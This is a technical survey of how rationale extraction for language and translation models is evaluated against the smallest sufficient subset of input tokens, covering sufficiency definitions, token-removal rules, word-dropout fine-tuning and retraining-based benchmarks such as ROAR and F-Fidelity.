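# Evaluating rationale extraction for neural sequence models against the smallest sufficient subset

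## Rationales and the smallest sufficient subset

Rationale extraction methods explain a language model's prediction by selecting a subset of the input tokens (words or pieces of words), called the rationale. Researchers developed these methods largely on text classifiers, which give a whole document one label, such as a star rating for a product review. In *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, Vafa, Deng and colleagues (2021) extended rationale extraction to sequence models, which write or translate text token by token, and defined the best rationale as the smallest subset of the input from which the model would still make the same prediction. Once somebody has found this subset for an example, anyone can evaluate an extraction method by comparing its output with it.

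### Predictions, scores and explanations

A sequence model assigns a probability to a text one token at a time. With $y_{1:T}$ for a text of $T$ tokens and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$, the model has the form

$$p(y_{1:T}) = f(y_1)\prod_{t=2}^{T} f(y_t \mid y_{<t}).$$

Here $f$ is the neural network, and each factor is a distribution over every token that could come next. In a translation model, each factor also depends on a source text. A text of $T$ tokens therefore involves $T$ separate predictions, and each may need its own explanation. Vafa and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, continuing "The Supreme Court on Tuesday rejected a challenge to the" with the word "constitutionality". Their rationale for that word consists of "Supreme", "Court", "challenge" and "the", and leaves out "on Tuesday".

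Many explanation methods for text are attribution methods, which score every input token for its importance to the prediction rather than producing a subset directly. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, sorts them by how they compute the scores. Perturbation methods delete, mask or replace a token and measure how much the output changes. Gradient methods differentiate the output with respect to the vectors that represent the tokens inside the model. Surrogate methods such as LIME fit a simple model to the original model's behavior near the input and use its weights as scores, while Shapley methods average a token's marginal contribution over many groups of other tokens. Some work uses attention weights, the proportions in which a transformer mixes information between positions, as the scores.

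Turning scores into a rationale requires a cut-off. Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, kept a fixed share of each document, between 10 and 30 per cent depending on the dataset. They took either the top-scoring tokens or the run of consecutive tokens with the highest total score. Vafa and colleagues instead added tokens in order of score until the model's original prediction returned, so the length varies by example. Both methods rank tokens individually. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, list among the assumptions behind such rankings that different parts of the input contribute independently, though they do not endorse this assumption. It is hard to maintain when two tokens have little effect separately but a large effect together.

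Jacovi and Goldberg also distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model's prediction depends on, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in a courtroom, where a judge might take an explanation of a prediction about reoffending at face value. They advise keeping human judgement and human-provided correct answers out of any test of faithfulness. They expect no method to be faithful everywhere, and argue for measuring degrees of faithfulness.

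Sufficiency is a form of faithfulness, since checking it requires only the model, but it concerns the model's behaviour. In *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces*, Chowdhury and Manocha (2026) apply the same smallest-subset goal to the written reasoning steps of language models, and they do not claim that deleting steps reveals the model's internal computation. Deleting tokens should not be taken to reveal it either.

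### The objective

Let $S$ be any subset of the positions before $t$, and let $y_S$ be the tokens at those positions. Vafa and colleagues define the optimal rationale for $y_t$ as a solution of

$$\underset{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,t-1\}}{\arg\min}\ |S| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \underset{y'}{\arg\max}\ p(y' \mid y_S) = y_t .$$

The subset $S$ must be sufficient, meaning that $y_t$ is still the most probable next token when the model is given only the tokens in $S$. It must also be as short as possible, because otherwise the full context would always qualify as a rationale, which explains nothing when the text is long.

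The full context satisfies the constraint only if $y_t$ is the model's top choice given everything before it. When the text is sampled from the model or written by a person, $y_t$ may be a less probable token, and there may be no sufficient subset. In one of their experiments, Vafa and colleagues kept only prompts that GPT-2 completed correctly. Most sequence models compute the prediction for position $t$ from their representation of $y_{t-1}$, so that token has to be in every rationale, and the search starts with it included. The search is difficult because the number of subsets doubles with every extra token, so Vafa and colleagues approximate the smallest sufficient subset with greedy rationalization, which adds one token at a time.

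An artificial example illustrates the objective with a context of four tokens, a, b, c and d, and a model with two possible outputs. Given all four tokens, the model picks one output with probability .90. The table gives the probability $p$ of that output for every subset of the context. With two outputs, a subset is sufficient when $p$ exceeds .5, and bold type marks the sufficient subsets. The example omits the rule about the last token to stay small.

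| Tokens kept | Value of p for each subset |
|---|---|
| 0 | none .10 |
| 1 | a .40, b .20, c .20, d .15 |
| 2 | ab .45, ac .44, ad .42, **bc .80**, bd .25, cd .25 |
| 3 | **abc .85**, abd .47, acd .46, **bcd .78** |
| 4 | **abcd .90** |

Four subsets are sufficient, and the smallest is bc. It excludes token a, even though a alone yields twice the probability that b or c alone does. Tokens b and c each yield a low probability alone but .80 together. Adding d to bc lowers the probability slightly, to .78, so a larger subset is not always better.

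Keeping the same top output is a fairly coarse requirement. The subset bc passes with a probability of .80 for that output, compared with .90 on the full context, and it would also have passed with .51. Chowdhury and Manocha distinguish this answer-preserving sufficiency from a stricter, distribution-preserving kind, which requires the whole predicted distribution to stay within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the original. If the probability in the example may change by at most .06, bc no longer qualifies and the smallest sufficient subset becomes abc. The objective of Vafa and colleagues uses answer-preserving sufficiency.

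For translation the objective needs only a small change. The model has a source text $x_{1:N}$ as well as the target tokens it has already produced, so a rationale has a source part $S_x$ and a target part $S_y$:

$$\underset{S_x,\,S_y}{\arg\min}\ |S_x| + |S_y| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \underset{y'}{\arg\max}\ p(y' \mid x_{S_x}, y_{S_y}) = y_t .$$

Source and target tokens count equally toward a rationale's size. In a translation from German to English, three German tokens and one English token make a rationale of size four. Each additional token in the context doubles the number of candidate rationales, so 20 source tokens and 10 earlier target tokens give $2^{30}$ candidates, about a billion. The split between source and target tokens can also be informative. If a rationale contains no source tokens, the model could have produced the word being explained from the earlier English tokens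 alone.

### Smallest and subset-minimal

"Minimal" has two meanings in this literature. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, call an explanation cardinally minimal if no other explanation has fewer elements, and subset-minimal if none of its proper subsets is an explanation. Every smallest sufficient subset is subset-minimal, but the converse fails. For example, suppose the model follows the logical rule $x_1$ OR ($x_2$ AND $x_3$), all three inputs are true, and a missing input counts as false. Then $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_2, x_3\}$ are both sufficient. Removing either input from the pair changes the prediction, so the pair is subset-minimal, but it is twice the size of $\{x_1\}$. The gap can be arbitrarily large. If the pair were replaced with a conjunction of ninety-nine inputs, a subset-minimal explanation could be ninety-nine times the size of the smallest one.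 The four-token table cannot show this difference, because every sufficient subset in it contains bc.

A weaker guarantee often goes by the same name. In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019) looked for what they call sufficient input subsets and wanted each to have no sufficient proper subset. They proved only that removing any *single* feature from a subset their algorithm finds makes it insufficient. The two conditions differ when three tokens are sufficient together, every pair of them is insufficient, and one of the three is sufficient alone. A search that deletes tokens one at a time and stops at the first failure keeps all three, because every deletion leaves an insufficient pair. Carter and colleagues' algorithm continues deleting after a failure, so it can find the single token, but it misses that token if it deletes it first. Neural networks can produce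 this pattern of sufficiency, and the dip from bc to bcd in the table is a mild case of the same irregularity.

The smallest sufficient subset may not be unique. If a passage names a country twice and one mention is enough to predict the capital, two rationales of equal size may be equally good. Vafa and colleagues require only one solution. It is therefore safer to compare a method's output with the optimum by size than by tokens, because a rationale with different tokens from the reference subset may be just as short and just as sufficient.

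### How rationales for classifiers differ

The idea that a rationale should be short and sufficient is older than its use with sequence models. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two networks together on beer reviews. A generator selected words from the review, and an encoder predicted the ratings from those words alone. The generator had no labels showing which words to pick. The training loss combined the squared error of the predicted rating with a penalty on the number of selected words and a penalty on breaks between them, which favoured whole phrases. When the target was the rating for appearance, about 96 per cent of the selected words fell inside sentences that human annotators had marked as describing it, compared with 81 per cent for an attention-based method.

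Later methods varied the design, and Vafa and colleagues write the common form as a selector $q$ and a predictor $p$ that training adjusts to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\ \mathbb{E}_{S \sim q(S \mid x, y)}\big[\log p(y \mid x_S) - \lambda |S|\big].$$

The first term rewards subsets that predict the label well, and the second penalizes each token in the subset by $\lambda$. Most such methods treat $q$ as a probability distribution over subsets, but the optimal $q$ is deterministic, apart from ties. To see this, fix $p$ and let $g(x, y, S)$ be the bracketed quantity. For a given document and label, the selector's score is the average of $g$ over the subsets it might draw. This average cannot exceed the largest value of $g$, and a selector that always returns the subset with that value reaches it. Since $q$ may differ from one document to the next, the argument holds for each document and so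 for the average over all of them. Randomizing lowers the score unless all the subsets that might be drawn tie for the largest $g$. In the four-token example with $\lambda = 0.5$, subset bc scores $-1.22$ and subset a scores $-1.42$, so a selector that chooses between them with equal probability averages $-1.32$.

The best a selector can do, therefore, is to solve a search problem for each document:

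$$\underset{S}{\arg\min}\ \ \lambda |S| - \log p(y \mid x_S).$$

This is close to the objective for sequence models, except that sufficiency is now a preference that a large enough $\lambda$ can override, rather than a condition. If we take the predicted output of the four-token example as the label and hold $p$ fixed, the optimum depends on $\lambda$ as follows (with natural logarithms).

| Price per token, λ | Optimal subset | Sufficient? |
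|---|---|---|
| below 0.057 | abcd | yes |
| 0.057 to 0.061 | abc | yes |
| 0.061 to 0.693 | bc | yes |
| 0.693 to 1.386 | a | no |
| above 1.386 | none | no |

When $\lambda$ exceeds 0.693, the second token of bc reduces the loss by less than the penalty it adds, and the optimum jumps to a, from which the model would predict the other output. Above 1.386, the optimum is no tokens at all. One could tune $\lambda$ to the middle row, but training uses a single $\lambda$ for a whole dataset, and the thresholds vary between documents. In a second document, for example, the empty input might already give the label a probability of .45, while one pair of tokens raises it to .80 and nothing smaller helps. The pair is then optimal only while $\lambda$ is below 0.29, so a setting of 0.5 would give the right answer for the first document and an empty rationale for the second.

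In practice, Jain and colleagues found that the model of Lei and colleagues, and a 2019 variant by Bastings, Aziz and Titov, tended to collapse and select either the complete text or none of it. They had to impose a rationale length to make a comparison possible. The soft penalty is probably only part of the reason for the collapse, since they also found that training the 2016 model was unstable and sensitive to its settings. Vafa and colleagues instead make sufficiency a hard constraint. An empty rationale can still satisfy it in principle, if the model would make the same prediction from no input.

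The two lines of work also explain different things. A classifier that receives only the selected words cannot have used any others, a kind of guarantee that Jain and colleagues call faithfulness by construction. This guarantee does not extend to a separate model, already trained on full texts, that a user wants to understand. The classifier objective also scores subsets against the true label $y$, whereas the sequence objective uses the model's own output, which may be wrong. This difference matters considerably to anyone trying to find out why a model made a mistake.

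Training a selector is harder for sequence models than for classifiers, because a classifier makes one prediction per text and a sequence model makes one at every position, each with its own rationale. Transformers are efficient because all these predictions share the same internal representations. Suppose the rationale for the fifth token is tokens 2 and 4, and the rationale for the fourth is tokens 1 and 3. The model predicts token 5 using its representation of token 4, which already contains information from tokens 1 and 3, so the prediction draws on tokens outside its rationale. Computing every position separately would prevent this. But one pass of a transformer over $T$ tokens takes on the order of $T^2$ operations, so $T$ separate passes take on the order of $T^3$, which Vafa and colleagues consider infeasible for training. Their method instead searches for each rationale after training,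 without a selector.

### Three readings of "sufficient"

Computing the probability of an output given part of the input requires choosing what the network receives when tokens are missing, and this choice changes what "sufficient" means. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) distinguishes three readings. In each, the features in $S$ keep their values from the original input $x$, and the remaining features take values from some other input $z$.

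*Baseline* sufficiency fixes $z$ in advance. The subset is sufficient if the model's top class is the same on the mixed input as on $x$. For text, a natural baseline is the mask token, a placeholder that appears throughout the training of some language models. Carter and colleagues instead used the average value of each feature and required the model's output to stay above a threshold. The weakness is that a subset may be sufficient against one baseline but not another.

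A subset $S$ is *probabilistically* sufficient if, when we hold its features fixed and draw the missing features from a distribution, the top class stays the same with probability at least $1-\delta$. This allows a few replacements to change the top class.

*Robust* sufficiency requires the top class to stay the same for every value the missing features could take within some region. Bassan, Eliav and Gur use a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around the original input, though some earlier work sets no limit. The robust reading suits safety-critical uses, where a single counterexample matters. Unlike the other readings, it also guarantees that adding a token never makes a sufficient subset insufficient, because fixing an extra feature only shrinks the set of inputs to check. However, it leads to longer explanations. La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021), in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations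 for NLP Models*, applied this reading to sentiment classifiers, letting the vectors that represent the left-out words vary. For the review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings", the smallest explanation was the entire review at a radius of only 0.1. La Malfa and colleagues expect the same outcome for most texts if the replacements are unbounded.

The objective for sequence models does not match any of the three exactly, but it is closest to the probabilistic reading because, in principle, $p(y' \mid y_S)$ averages the model's predictions over all the ways of filling in the missing tokens. The difference is that it averages probabilities and then takes the top token, while the probabilistic reading finds the top class for each filling and counts how often it stays the same. With two outputs, suppose 40 per cent of fillings give the original output a probability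 of .99 and the other 60 per cent give it .45. The average is about .67, so the subset is sufficient by Vafa and colleagues' definition, even though the model's top output would change for most fillings. Conversely, if 60 per cent of fillings give the original output .55 and the rest give it .10, it stays on top for most fillings, but the average is only .37, so the subset is not sufficient.

The values in the four-token table therefore depend on a removal rule, which specifies what the model receives in place of the missing tokens. A different rule could change every value except the .90 for the full context, where nothing is missing, and could produce a different smallest sufficient subset. The model's ability to handle the inputs a rule produces also matters. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines importance scores as faithful if they predict the effects of a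 stated family of interventions within a tolerance and the model was trained on inputs altered in that way. For masking, the second condition requires training on masked contexts, so an ordinary sequence model trained only on complete contexts does not meet it.

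## Deciding what the model sees when tokens are left out

Whether a rationale is sufficient depends on how the left-out tokens are handled. GPT-2's rationale for "constitutionality" keeps four of the ten words before it. Two people who handle the other six differently can disagree about whether those four are sufficient, and each can be right about what they measured.

### Six removal rules

The table applies six common rules to the Supreme Court sentence, counting each word as one token.

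| Removal rule | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Deletion, closing up positions | "Supreme Court challenge the" at positions 1 to 4 |
| Deletion, keeping positions | the same four words at positions 2, 3, 8 and 10 |
| Placeholder | "\_ Supreme Court \_ \_ \_ \_ challenge \_ the" |
| Zero vectors | the four words, and a vector of zeros at each of the other six positions |
| Attention masking | all ten words, but no position can draw information from the six |
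| Sampled replacements | "The Supreme Court in June heard a challenge from the", and many other fillings |

Closing the gaps left by missing tokens works with any model that accepts text, but it puts words that were far apart next to each other. A transformer receives each token's position as separate information, so a tester with access to the model can keep the remaining tokens in their original positions, as Vafa and colleagues do. This gives the same result as masking attention to the missing tokens in every layer, because either way those tokens can't affect the prediction. Leaving the tokens out is faster. On GPT-2 Large, finding a greedy rationale took 0.30 seconds on average, compared with 1.22 seconds when the model processed the full input with masks.

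Placeholders suit masked language models such as BERT, which learn to fill in blanks marked by a special mask token. GPT-2 and similar models have no such token, so researchers have tried different substitutes. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, used a random vector for two small models of this type. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, replaced each missing word with the string "UNKWORDS". *LEX-EC* (2026), an audit of language models that infer personality from text, uses an underscore, on the grounds that substitute words bring new associations and deletion puts words side by side that were originally apart. The audit also merges runs of underscores, which hides how many words are missing. An underscore is still text, though, and a model may continue the passage as if it were a fill-in-the-blank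 exercise.

Zero vectors carry no such associations, but they correspond to no token in the vocabulary. Sampled replacements give the model fluent text but require a second model. *ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) takes its replacements from RoBERTa, a masked language model, so its importance scores depend partly on RoBERTa's predictions. People who can reach a model only through a company's interface can change the text but not the positions, vectors or attention, so they are limited to deletion, placeholder words and replacements.

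### The sum over missing tokens

In principle, the objective for sequence models leaves no choice of removal rule. It refers to a conditional probability, $p(y' \mid y_S)$, and the model's predictions on full contexts already determine its value. Suppose a candidate rationale for the third token of a text keeps only the first. The exact probability, as Vafa and colleagues write it, is

$$p(y_3 \mid y_1) = \sum_k f(y_3 \mid y_1, y_2 = k)\, f(y_2 = k \mid y_1).$$

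The sum runs over every token $k$ in the vocabulary. Each term is the prediction with $k$ as the second token, weighted by the probability of $k$.

The calculation becomes harder when a missing token comes before one that the rationale keeps. The kept token is then evidence about the missing one, and the weights have to reflect this. If $z$ stands for one way of filling all the missing positions, the general form is

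$$p(y_t \mid y_S) = \frac{\sum_z \prod_{i=1}^{t} f(y_i \mid y_{<i})}{\sum_z \prod_{i=1}^{t-1} f(y_i \mid y_{<i})},$$

where the tokens at the missing positions take their values from $z$. For example, suppose the first token is missing and was either a or b, with equal probability. Token a would make the kept second token likely (.9) and token b would make it unlikely (.1). The output in question has probability .2 after a and .8 after b. A plain average gives .5, but the kept token makes a nine times as probable as b, so the exact value is .9 × .2 + .1 × .8 = .26. The output falls from an even chance to well below one, so anyone who samples replacements from left to right, ignoring the words that come later, can get the verdict on sufficiency wrong.

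The sum is too large to compute for a realistic rationale. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so the six missing words in the Supreme Court sentence can be filled in about $10^{28}$ ways. The usual shortcut is to pass the incomplete context to the network and treat its output, $f(y_t \mid y_S)$, as if it were $p(y_t \mid y_S)$. A model is called compatible if the two are equal. Training on complete contexts does not determine how a model behaves on incomplete ones, so there is no reason to expect an ordinary sequence model to be compatible.

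Training gives GPT-2 reasonable predictions for what follows "the" at the start of a text. But when Vafa and colleagues gave it a lone "the" at any later position, with the earlier tokens left out, the most probable next token was "the" again. An exact average over the missing words would hardly favour "the the". Such failures affect the search for rationales because every search starts from nearly empty contexts. If the model repeats itself until it has received enough words, the rationale will include words that were needed only to stop the repetition.

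### Fine-tuning for compatibility

Vafa and colleagues repair this by training the model on incomplete contexts. They sample a text from the training data, sample a subset $S$ of its positions, and train the model to predict each token from only those earlier tokens that are in $S$:

$$\max_f\ \mathbb{E}_{y_{1:T}}\ \mathbb{E}_{S}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log f(y_t \mid y_{S<t})\right].$$

Word dropout trains the model to predict from incomplete inputs by making the attention layers ignore a random selection of tokens. Vafa and colleagues rely on a proof by Jethani and colleagues that the best solution to this training objective predicts correctly from every subset of tokens, so its predictions are also compatible with each other.

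The choice of distribution for $S$ turned out to be important. Choosing uniformly among all subsets is the same as keeping each token with probability 1/2. For a GPT-2 input of 1,024 tokens, 99 per cent of such subsets would contain between 464 and 560 tokens, and the probability of a subset with fewer than 10 is below $10^{-284}$. Rationales usually have fewer than 20 tokens, so the search needs the model to predict tokens late in the sequence from only a few earlier ones, and training on uniformly chosen subsets would never cover this case.

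The repaired scheme uses the full context half the time. Otherwise, it draws a size uniformly between 1 and the length of the text and keeps a random subset of that size. Under this scheme, about one training text in 230 keeps fewer than 10 tokens. For translation, Vafa and colleagues again use the full context half the time, and otherwise drop each token with probability $1 - 1/T$, where $T$ is the length of the source or target sequence. This leaves an average of one source token and one target token per attention head, though different heads within a layer can keep different tokens.

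They tested the approach on an artificial language in which the correct prediction is known for every subset of tokens. Each string has 19 tokens: 17 random binary digits, an equals sign, and the majority digit. If a model receives only some of the digits, each hidden digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the correct probability follows from the binomial distribution. With no digits visible, the probability that the answer is 1 is .5. A single visible 1 raises it to .60, and three visible 1s raise it to .79. A small transformer trained with word dropout came close to the correct values, while the predictions of one trained in the ordinary way did not reflect the uncertainty. Both had a perplexity of 1.8 on complete strings, so a standard evaluation would have missed this difference. (Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about each next token, and lower is better.) The example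 also shows that the objective is easy to satisfy, since even for a perfectly compatible model, the equals sign and a single 1 form a sufficient subset for the answer 1.

Fine-tuning did not harm the larger models' performance on complete contexts, as the table shows. BLEU scores a translation by its overlap with reference translations, and higher is better.

| Model and measure | Standard training | With word dropout |
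|---|---|---|
| Majority-class transformer, perplexity | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| GPT-2 Large, perplexity | 18.3 | 17.1 |
| German–English translation, BLEU | 34.8 | 34.8 |

Vafa and colleagues attribute GPT-2's improvement to the fine-tuning data, which resembles the test texts more closely than GPT-2's original training data does. Word dropout probably has little to do with the improvement.

Vafa and colleagues also repeated one of their experiments on GPT-2 without fine-tuning. The prompts contain a word such as "Japan" and lead the model towards a related word such as "Tokyo". Greedy rationales averaged 13.1 tokens on the original model and 7.1 on the fine-tuned one. Rationales from the six attribution methods were also longer on the original model, by 4 to 34 per cent. The order of the seven methods by length was the same on both models, which is reassuring for comparisons between methods. The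 lengths themselves are less reliable, since nearly half of an average greedy rationale on the original model may be there because of how GPT-2 handles missing tokens. They could not find the smallest sufficient rationales for the original model because an exhaustive search took too long.

### Out-of-distribution inputs and the random seed

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) compared five rules for removing tokens: deletion, the mask token, zero vectors, attention masking, and averaging over replacements generated by a language model. They trained BERT and RoBERTa classifiers with ten random seeds on two tasks: SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, and SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive. They then removed a random 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the tokens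 and measured accuracy. Every rule removed the same tokens, so differences in accuracy between the rules reflect how well the model handles each kind of gap. A drop in accuracy is not by itself evidence of a problem, because accuracy has to fall when information is missing.

Attention masking and the mask token did best. On SNLI, the better of the two beat the third-best rule by up to 1.6 percentage points for BERT and up to 5.5 points for RoBERTa. Zero vectors were up to 10.5 points worse than the mask token for BERT on SST-2. Averaging over replacements, the rule closest to the exact sum, was regularly more than 10 points behind the best rule. This is surprising, since a correct average should make the best use of the remaining words. The generated text is the more likely cause. If a review's key adjective is removed and the generator fills in "dull", the classifier receives evidence that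 was not in the review.

Hase and colleagues then changed the training by adding, for every example in a batch, a copy with the same label that kept only 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of its tokens, chosen at random. Accuracy on reduced inputs rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between removal rules almost disappeared. Accuracy on complete inputs fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. They recommend combining this training with deletion, attention masking or the mask token. Vafa and colleagues developed their word dropout independently in the same year, and Hase and colleagues describe the two solutions as equivalent when the removal rule is attention masking.

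Hase and colleagues make a more careful argument for the extra training than the usual one. Hooker and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that when a model performs worse on an out-of-distribution input, it is hard to tell whether the missing information or the unfamiliar input is responsible. Hase and colleagues reply that there is no such ambiguity for a single trained model, because the tester replaced some tokens and this changed the prediction. They argue instead that the explanation misleads its readers, who expect the important words to show what the model has learned from its data. On inputs unlike any in the data, the output depends largely on other things, such as the random seed that set the initial weights and the model prior, meaning the tendencies that the designers' choices give a model before it learns anything.

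Their example is a BERT model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. Removing the only word leaves a mask token, which never appeared in this training. A word's importance is its score minus the mask token's score, which the training data did not constrain. Suppose that one seed gives the mask token a .9 probability of being positive and another gives it .3. If both models give "good" a probability of .95, its importance is .05 in the first and .65 in the second. The seed also affects which subsets are sufficient, since an empty rationale is sufficient for every positive word with the first seed and for every negative word with the second.

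The argument does not show that the seed has a large effect in practice, and Hase and colleagues acknowledge that training on reduced inputs may not eliminate it. But such training changed sufficiency scores a great deal on SNLI, though much less on the other datasets. On SNLI, they searched for rationales by drawing random subsets and keeping the best. For ordinary models, these rationales had an average sufficiency score of −1.5 points, meaning the models were slightly more confident with the rationale alone than with the full input. For models trained on reduced inputs, the score was 15.4 points, which is much worse. Hase and colleagues conclude that out-of-distribution inputs make it easier to find a subset that happens to push the model's confidence towards 1.

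This is the opposite of what happened with GPT-2, where training on incomplete contexts made sufficient subsets shorter. The two results are compatible because unfamiliar inputs can make sufficient subsets look either too short or too long. A classifier with three labels can easily output the original label by accident. A language model that chooses among 50,000 tokens rarely will, and it may need extra words before its output makes sense. Testers therefore cannot assume that an ordinary model gives a safe upper or lower bound on the size of the smallest sufficient subset.

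### Does fine-tuning explain a different model?

Zhao and Shan argue that fine-tuning takes too much compute for large models and that the resulting rationale may reflect the reasoning of the fine-tuned model rather than that of the original. Whether the compute is prohibitive depends on the model. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, in 15 hours on a single GPU. Zhao and Shan tested other methods on models with up to 6.7 billion parameters but ran greedy rationalization only on a GPT-2 with 354 million, because it required so much compute.

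The more serious objection is that the perplexity and BLEU checks compare averages, and two models can have the same average while making different predictions on many individual texts. A subtler problem is that word dropout on human-written text trains a model to predict what people would write given the remaining words, whereas the exact sum refers to what the original model would write. These predictions differ where the original model makes mistakes. Suppose it wrongly names Sydney as the capital of Australia. The words "capital", "Australia" and "is" may be sufficient for "Sydney" in the original model, while fine-tuning on correct text teaches it to answer "Canberra" from the same three words. Sampling the training texts from the original model would remove this mismatch in principle, since the ideal solution would then be the original model's own conditional probabilities.

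One reply is to use the fine-tuned model for the task itself. Hase and colleagues train the classifier on reduced inputs from the outset, so the model they explain is the one that performs the task. They criticise an earlier method, EVAL-X, for judging explanations with a separate model, which is the same fault that Zhao and Shan find in fine-tuning. This reply works for developers who can choose how to train their model, but it does not help someone who wants to know why an existing model made a particular mistake.

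Another reply is that leaving the model unchanged does not avoid the problem. Zhao and Shan's own method, ReAGent, repeatedly replaces a random 30 per cent of the context with RoBERTa's predictions and raises the scores of the replaced tokens when the probability of the output falls. This keeps the inputs fairly natural. But to evaluate the scores, Zhao and Shan set random parts of the token vectors to zero, which tests the original models on a kind of input they were never trained on.

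The evidence on both sides is inconclusive for language models. A sensible minimum is to report how often the original and fine-tuned models predict the same top token from the full context, and to explain only those matching predictions. The two models may still use the context differently when their predictions match.

### Evaluating with retrained models

Other researchers accept that evaluation needs a different model and build one. Hooker and colleagues introduced the best-known version, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). An attribution method ranks the features of every example in a dataset. The tester removes the top-ranked share from each example, trains a new model on what remains, and measures its accuracy. A large drop in accuracy suggests that the method identified informative features. Hooker and colleagues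 train five models for each combination of method and share removed, to average out random variation. Comparing seven methods with four different shares removed would take 140 training runs, which few people could afford for a language model.

ROAR tests the data rather than a given model. If two features carry the same information and the original model used only one, the retrained model can switch to the other, and accuracy may not fall until both are removed. The retrained model can also learn from the pattern of gaps, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out for missing pixels. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) processed importance maps without using the model or the data. This could not have added information about the model's decisions, yet the ROAR scores often improved. They trace this to a bias towards blurry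 masks on image datasets. It is unclear how far that bias carries over to text, but a better ROAR score is weak evidence of a better explanation for text as well as images. Since ROAR scores a whole dataset at once, it also cannot test whether a particular subset of tokens is sufficient for a particular prediction.

In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) avoid retraining the model for each explanation method. They fine-tune one copy on inputs with random parts missing, up to 10 per cent by default, and use it to evaluate every explanation. The random masks do not depend on any explanation, so they cannot leak information from one. During evaluation, F-Fidelity removes random selections from the part of the input that an explanation marks as important or unimportant, but never more than the 10 per cent used in fine-tuning. Comparing two attribution methods on an image dataset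 took 4,026 seconds with F-Fidelity and 7,378 with ROAR.

Zheng and colleagues also measured how much accuracy models lose when 10 per cent of the input is missing, before and after this fine-tuning.

| Model and task | Original model, complete → reduced | Fine-tuned copy, complete → reduced |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, images (CIFAR-100) | 73.2% → 41.8% | 73.1% → 73.0% |
| LSTM, film reviews (SST-2) | 82.5% → 79.8% | 82.7% → 79.2% |
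| Transformer, film reviews (SST-2) | 80.9% → 73.3% | 80.7% → 78.9% |

The image model collapses without fine-tuning, while the text models lose much less. Zheng and colleagues conclude that text models are naturally robust and that simpler scores are often good enough for them. When they added increasing amounts of noise to explanations on two text datasets, the simple scores ranked the results almost perfectly. However, telling a good explanation from a noisy copy is easier than comparing two serious methods. The text models were also small classifiers, and the transformer still lost more than seven points when only a tenth of the words were missing, far fewer than a sufficiency test removes.

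For this reason, F-Fidelity cannot check a smallest sufficient subset. If a rationale keeps 7 tokens of a 40-token context, testing its sufficiency means removing 33 tokens, but F-Fidelity removes at most four by default. Raising the limit brings back the objection that the fine-tuned model is a different model from the original. When Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned the image model with a larger share of its input missing, it became more robust but agreed less often with the original model's predictions.

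In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023), Madsen, Reddy and Chandar propose a solution closer to that of Hase and colleagues. They include masking when they fine-tune the model itself, so masked inputs are in distribution and testers need no second model. This suits models that already have a mask token. A sequence model without one has to learn an equivalent, for example through word dropout with attention masking.

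### Current decoder models

Most of this evidence comes from classifiers and from GPT-2. More recent work tests larger decoder models, which generate text from left to right, but mainly on classification and multiple-choice questions. Kamp and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia-160M and GPT-Neo-125M as classifiers and computed sufficiency scores for human rationales. Deleting the words outside the rationale and masking them gave similar scores for all four models, including the two decoders, Pythia and GPT-Neo. However, these scores are averages over datasets, so the two rules could still disagree about many individual rationales. Both decoders are also very small by current standards, with 160 million parameters or fewer.

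Among other models, Sridhar and colleagues tested the decoder Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on medical exam questions with up to 90 per cent of the words replaced. They measured missingness bias, which is the shift in how often the model gives each answer when words are missing. Their correction method, MCal, leaves the model frozen and changes its output scores from $z$ to $Wz + b$. They fit $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected answer on a reduced input matches the model's answer on the complete input, preferably with a separate correction for each share of missing words. Across images, text and tables, MCal reduced the bias and was competitive with full retraining.

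MCal partly answers Zhao and Shan, since it targets the original model's behaviour and leaves the network's weights unchanged. But it is hard to extend to next-token prediction. $W$ and $b$ contain 20 numbers for a question with four answers, but would contain 2.5 billion for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, over three times the number of parameters in GPT-2 Large. Sridhar and colleagues suggest a diagonal $W$ when there are many classes, which reduces the count to 100,000. Missingness bias is also an aggregate measure, so a low bias does not make a model's predictions on individual subsets trustworthy. The model could give each answer as often as before while changing its answer to most of the questions.

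*Delta* (2025) gives the example of masking "moldy" in "There is a moldy banana on the table". A language model may then fall back on typical patterns and associate the banana with "yellow". *Delta* treats this as a source of hallucination, and it is one when the goal is to describe the banana correctly. For a test of sufficiency, however, this response is close to ideal, because an exact average over the missing word would also favour typical bananas. It would be a problem if the model reacted to the placeholder itself.

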